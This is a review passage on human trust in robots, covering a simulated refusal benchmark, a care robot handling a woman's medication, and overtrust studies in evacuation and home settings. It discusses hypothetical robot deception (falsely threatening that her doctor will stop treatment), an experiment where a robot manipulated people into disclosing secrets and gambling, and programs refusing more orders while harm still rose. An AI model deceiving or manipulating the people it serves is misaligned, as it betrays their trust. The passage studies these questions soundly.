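In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) describe the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulated test of safety and trust for robot control programs. A simulated person gives the program a series of orders, some of them dangerous. The program can obey, ask for clarification, suggest something else, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with a reason, with a reason and some empathy, or with a reason and a safer alternative. The test records how often obedience leads to harm, how often the program refuses, whether its refusals are justified, and how much the simulated person trusts it.

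Only some of the trust figures come from people, and a formula produced the rest. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 volunteers, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to read ten short scenes in which someone gives a robot a risky order, such as to lift a crate that is too heavy for it.

| Robot's conduct | Trust | Who or what produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a risky order | 2.8 out of 7 | Volunteers |
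| Refuses with empathy | 6.1 out of 7 | Volunteers |
| Refuses and offers a safer alternative | 6.2 out of 7 | Volunteers |
| Always obeys | 0.16 out of 1 | Simulation |
| Four trained programs, familiar conditions | 0.94 to 0.99 out of 1 | Simulation |
| The same programs, harder conditions | 0.46 to 0.58 out of 1 | Simulation |

The volunteers' ratings are strong evidence that people prefer a robot that refuses an obviously dangerous order to one that obeys it. They are weaker evidence about how a robot should refuse, because the two kinds of refusal scored almost the same and nobody rated a plain "no". Every order was clearly risky, so the ratings don't measure how much trust a robot loses by refusing a harmless one.

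The simulated figures need more caution. The formula raises trust when the robot gives an explanation or an order ends safely, and lowers it when obedience causes harm. Kuzmenko and Shvai report that refusals with explanations help to sustain trust, but a program that gives explanations scores higher partly because they wrote the formula that way. They also set a "balanced" trust level of about 0.7, meant to discourage both overtrust and undertrust. This is just the volunteers' average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. It includes ratings of robots that obeyed dangerous orders, and it does not measure how much trust a robot deserves.

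The simulation is still useful for comparing programs under the same assumptions. When information was noisier and people were less predictable, the trained programs refused orders much more often, yet more of the dangerous orders ended in harm. Kuzmenko and Shvai conclude that safety and trust are only loosely connected, and they plan to test this with video and physical robots.

### What the findings favour when she refuses her tablet

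In the runaway train experiments, people blamed robots more than humans for standing by, so they might also harshly judge a robot that watched the woman miss dose after dose. That is a reason for the robot to act when she first refuses. But the miners had not chosen to be on the track, whereas she is risking only her own health and has a right to decide about it. Reminding her again respects that right and is better than doing nothing.

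If the reminders fail, the robot could frighten her by falsely claiming that her doctor will stop treating her. Wächter and Lindner's results are slightly against lying, although about half of their participants would have wanted Jonas to lie. The results give more support to honest persuasion, which some participants suggested without being asked.

The choice is harder if the missed dose becomes dangerous and she has told the robot not to phone her daughter. Starr and colleagues' results support phoning if it would do the most good overall. Myers and Everett's results support following a rule, but what the robot should do then depends on the rule. A robot that promised never to phone would have to stay silent, while one that told her on the first day that it would phone in an emergency, after warning her, would have to phone. The students who objected strongly to the forbidden film also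 cared about what people had agreed. A designer who wants to be trusted in both cases should therefore agree the rule with her before an emergency, and none of the findings supports phoning in secret.

Suppose she orders the robot to tell her daughter that she has taken the tablet. Jackson and Williams's experiment suggests that the robot should not ask whether she means the morning or evening tablet, because the question would imply that it is willing to lie. The work on refusals supports saying no, giving a reason and offering an alternative, such as letting her ring her daughter herself. Judging by the firefighting game, she may be annoyed at first but accept the refusal later.

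A robot run by a language model may inherit the model's biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that such models consistently favour inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". A robot might therefore stay silent more often if its model is prompted with "Should I phone her daughter?" than with "Should I keep this to myself?", although both questions concern the same choice.

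### Differences between people and cultures

An average can hide disagreement. Sixteen students wanted Jonas to tell a white lie and 14 did not, so no policy on white lies would have satisfied both groups. People also differ in whether they think a robot can be judged morally at all, as the many exclusions from Starr and colleagues' study show. In the firefighting game, players with more negative feelings about robots reported less trust after the refusal (a correlation of −0.38) but not before the game, so such feelings may matter little until a robot lets someone down.

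Prejudice can also affect which refusals people like. Starr and colleagues cite research suggesting that the moral language people like most in a robot may appeal to them partly because it fits gender stereotypes. A company that chose the most popular wording could reinforce those stereotypes.

There is little evidence on how culture affects these judgments. The Japanese results suggest that people outside the United States also blame robots for inaction, but two countries are a small sample. Wen and colleagues think their American participants may have found rules more familiar than duties based on roles, and they want to repeat the experiment elsewhere. In a society where people talk more about what a good daughter or a good carer owes a parent, a robot might gain more trust by citing its role. Wächter and Lindner draw on a theory that people everywhere share the same ten basic values,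 but they accept that the weight of each value must be established for each culture.

Age may matter more than nationality in how people judge care robots. Kuzmenko and Shvai's volunteers had an average age of 22, and the oldest person in Wächter and Lindner's experiment was 32. In the table-setting study, older adults liked the politest robot less than younger adults did, so the two groups may also disagree about when a robot should lie, phone someone or refuse. A student judging Jonas is probably much younger than Mr Smith and has never had to live with a robot that prompts them to take their tablets.

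## Can ethical rules lead people to trust a robot too much?

Ethical rules can cause overtrust if they raise people's trust more than they improve the robot. In two well-known experiments, people followed robots they had good reason to doubt, though nobody had told them the robots were ethical. It is less certain that ethical rules make overtrust worse, because researchers have tested only some of the steps by which they might.

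*Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes a definition of overtrust based on risk. A person overtrusts a robot if she underestimates how likely it is to fail her, how much she would lose if it did, or both. The woman with the heart tablets might know that her robot sometimes loses count but not that a second tablet could be dangerous.

### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. Schneier quotes the university's account of the procedure in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the real purpose of the study. Each volunteer was asked to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide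 Robot" on its side to a conference room, then fill in a survey and read a magazine article there. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. With several, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood in the smoke with its red lights on, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different door, which had exit signs.

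In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just watched it perform badly. The researchers also ran smaller exploratory tests. In one, Gizmodo reports, the robot directed six people to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives the totals for all 42 volunteers, and the third row below shows those totals minus the other two groups.

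| Group | People | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other exploratory runs | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The researchers had expected people to abandon a robot that had already failed. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), they suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. When asked why they had followed the robot, several participants mentioned its sign, which lit up during the evacuation.

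Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable. Smoke filled the way the volunteers had come in, as one reader of Schneier's blog pointed out, and a guide robot might know where the fire was. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because it had no visible way out. But only six people faced that choice, and all six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

### Orange juice in a plant

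Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found a similar result outside an emergency. Their 40 participants, aged 19 to 60, came one at a time to a house, supposedly for lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so they dealt with the friend's robot. It worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong instruction and occasionally drove in the wrong direction.

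The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied.

People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were not clearly less likely to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on the request, including whether they could undo its effects. People with a low opinion of the robot still threw away the letters, so the experiment found too much reliance rather than too much trust.

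In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues later sorted the participants' explanations into categories, which could overlap. Twenty-six of the 40 described something like being on autopilot, such as simply following instructions. Eight said they would normally have acted differently or mentioned that they were in an experiment, and six expressed regret.

### Did people trust the robot or the researchers?

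Participants in both experiments may have been trusting the researchers. People expect a university to keep its volunteers safe, and Robinette and colleagues had asked participants to follow the robot. Readers of Schneier's blog suggested that the robot was only a stand-in for the experimenters, and doubted that everyone believed the fire was real. Some of Salem and colleagues' participants did see the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer. Nobody asked them directly whether they obeyed because they were in an experiment, so more of them may have done so than said so.

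This objection makes it hard to say how people would behave in a real fire, but robots outside laboratories also have institutions behind them. One participant in Salem and colleagues' study trusted that the robot had "been programmed appropriately". The woman might likewise take an extra tablet because she trusts the company that made her robot or the clinic that recommended it. If neither has checked how it counts tablets, she is making a mistake whether she trusts the robot or the people. Researchers could separate these two kinds of trust by having an illuminated arrow give the same directions as the robot. If people followed both equally often, the robot itself would have added little to their trust.

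Later experiments suggest that people do not always follow robots. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner, who worked on the 2016 study, describes a virtual evacuation in which 75% of participants followed a robot towards an exit. This fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and less than 12% if both happened. He says his group's attempts to check its simulations with physical robots have had "mixed results". Outside his own group, he knew of only one experiment in which a physical robot evacuated human participants, and about 12% of them followed it.

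The perfect score in the smoke therefore probably owed much to the circumstances, including the lack of a crowd to follow. People may also see guiding someone to a meeting room as a different job from guiding them out of a fire, and so might excuse a failure at the first. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) offers slight support for this, since robots seemed to lose less trust when they failed at an unrelated task, but only nine people took part. In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner still held to the original conclusion that people tend to overtrust robots in emergencies.

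### How an ethical code could have the same effect

The sign on the evacuation robot stated its purpose but gave no evidence that it could find the exit. An ethical code might mislead people in a similar way. Suppose the woman's robot promises on its first day never to put her at risk. One evening a fault erases its record that she has taken her tablet, and it reminds her again. She half remembers swallowing it, but takes another because she thinks such a considerate robot would not ask twice without a reason. She has treated the robot's principles as evidence that its memory is reliable. Salem and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which a faulty robot repeats a reminder and a person with dementia takes an overdose.

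Experiments offer some support for the idea that people infer a robot's competence from its good character. Viewers who disliked the robot Ray's moral answers also rated it as less reliable, and a label listing ethical principles increased trust in the ability of recruitment software. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, found that a robot's attentiveness can make up for poor performance. Eighty students took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes marked with the key to a code. The dog either found useful cubes or made mistakes. It also either kept its distance and ignored the student, or followed her around, dancing when she found a useful cube and lowering its head when she did not.

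Students trusted the ability of an attentive dog that searched badly about as much as that of a dog that searched well. If the dog was inattentive, they trusted it much less when it searched badly. But paying attention to someone is not the same as following ethical rules, and the students risked little more than a slower game.

A hidden person controlled the dog, so the experiment also cannot show how people respond to a robot run by a language model. Such a robot could ask about the woman's sore hip and give a principled reason for every instruction, including a mistaken one. That might have a stronger effect than a dance, but this is a guess.

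The table sets out what would have to happen for an ethical code to cause overreliance.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stated code makes a robot seem more ethical | Labels listing principles raised trust in software | Tested on software; conjecture for robots |
| People then think the robot more competent | Ray's moral answers affected ratings of its reliability; attentiveness helped Manor and colleagues' dog | Tested with moral answers and attentiveness; conjecture for codes |
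| People therefore check the robot less or obey it more | In Salem and colleagues' experiment, lower trust did not clearly reduce compliance | Conjecture, with some evidence against it |
| The code does not improve the robot's conduct to match | The robot in Pisa promised to roll a die, but its "mood" decided whether it did | Known to be possible; frequency unknown |

The third step is the weakest. If people obey a robot whatever they think of it, an ethical code that improves their opinion of it cannot make them much more obedient. The code could matter more when people would otherwise hesitate, such as before throwing away a paper medicine chart or telling the robot a secret.

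A code can cause moral overtrust, in which people expect more honesty or discretion from a robot than they will get. This is a particular concern when people share secrets. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot used manipulative techniques to obtain sensitive personal information and persuade people to gamble. In another experiment, a very human-like robot got people to obey morally questionable requests that broke rules set beforehand. A published promise of confidentiality might make such manipulation easier, though this too is conjecture.

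A code can also reassure people about a danger it does not cover. Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, does not address the danger of relying on a robot too much or too little. A company could truthfully advertise that its robot meets the standard even if nobody has examined what happens when an owner believes a mistaken reminder from it.

### How far should people trust a robot, and for what?

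Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, object to the assumption that people will use robots only if they trust them, an assumption that encourages designers to maximize trust. They accept much of the philosophical case against trusting machines. But they think telling people not to trust robots is futile, because trust is partly emotional and people naturally attribute human qualities to things they deal with repeatedly.

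They would therefore ask how much people should trust a particular robot, and for what purpose. Designers should start with the robot's task and its possible effects on users, then identify the minimum trust people need to use it effectively without harmful side effects. The woman needs to trust her robot's clock enough to act on a reminder, but she does not need to believe that the robot loves her. A designer who encouraged that belief would be trying to increase trust for no good purpose. Carli and Najjar regard this as a form of manipulation, and would rather improve the robot's actual properties, so that it is transparent rather than only appearing so.

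However, a woman who gave an excellent robot only the minimum trust necessary would be undertrusting it. The minimum also depends on the robot's job. Wagner thinks an evacuation robot should act as an authority figure, because people often don't leave. Six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993, some people were still at their desks. But he would put such a robot in a building only if its developers had shown that it would do no harm. A robot that hands out tablets has more time, so it can let its owner argue.

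Aroyo and colleagues drew up a research agenda after a 2020 workshop with 25 participants from robotics, law, philosophy and other fields. They want a shared definition of overtrust and more research on how deception and human-like design contribute to it. They also propose studying who is responsible for preventing overtrust, how liability law should divide the risks, and how to teach people to recognise misplaced trust. They do not mention ethical codes as a cause of overtrust, though they say their list is incomplete.

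### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Robinette told R&D World that robots "need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted". This is sensible, but a robot must first recognise its own errors, and people may not listen to the warning. An experimenter told several of his volunteers that the robot had broken down, yet only three of the 42 left by the marked exit. Those who were told may have assumed that someone had since repaired it. A warning at the moment of danger ("I have lost my way, so follow the exit signs") might work better. The test of an AI financial adviser cannot show whether warnings reduce overtrust, because every description of the certificate or the proof included a warning.

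A robot could also show how confident it is, but this helps only if its stated confidence matches its record. If the robot is right 70 out of 100 times when it says it is 70% sure that the woman has taken her tablet, she can use the number to decide whether to check the box. Carli and Najjar describe robots that imitate human doubt by hesitating, and others that talk to themselves while working out what to do. Talking to themselves made robots seem more competent and trustworthy, so imitating careful thought could increase overtrust instead of reducing it.

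Explanations have been tested more directly, and the results are worrying. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, recruited 240 Americans for a simulated evacuation. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, making an unnecessary figure of eight around some cubicles on the way. During the emergency, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. It asked the participant to follow it, and in three of the four versions it gave a reason. The group without a message came from an earlier experiment.

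| Reason in the robot's message | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| Message without a reason | 22% |
| "I am a robot" | 25% |
| "I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last two messages persuaded significantly more people than silence did. The increases for the two uninformative messages could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that such messages work. But even the most persuasive reason was a poor one, because the two exits were equally far away. Participants could not check the robot's claim, and the robot had just led them in circles.

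Explanations can therefore make people more willing to follow a robot without helping them judge whether they should. Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations may cause overtrust, a problem that the engineers who drafted the IEEE 7001 transparency standard also recognised. A fair test of explanations as a remedy would include some that reveal a mistake. If the robot said, "I am reminding you because I have no record of today's tablet", the woman could remember taking it and realise the record was wrong. Researchers should count how often people reject bad advice as well as how often they accept good advice.

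It is harder to tell whether making robots less human-like would reduce overtrust. Aroyo and colleagues want designers to allow for people's tendency to see machines as human and to counteract it where it misleads them. But people can also come to trust a robot that does not look human. Manor and colleagues cite their earlier work on a robot resembling a desk lamp. People trusted it more to do its job when it turned and leaned towards them as they talked about their plans, and some took its attentiveness as a sign that it could handle complex tasks. Removing a care robot's face may therefore do little to prevent overtrust if the robot still behaves as though it is listening.
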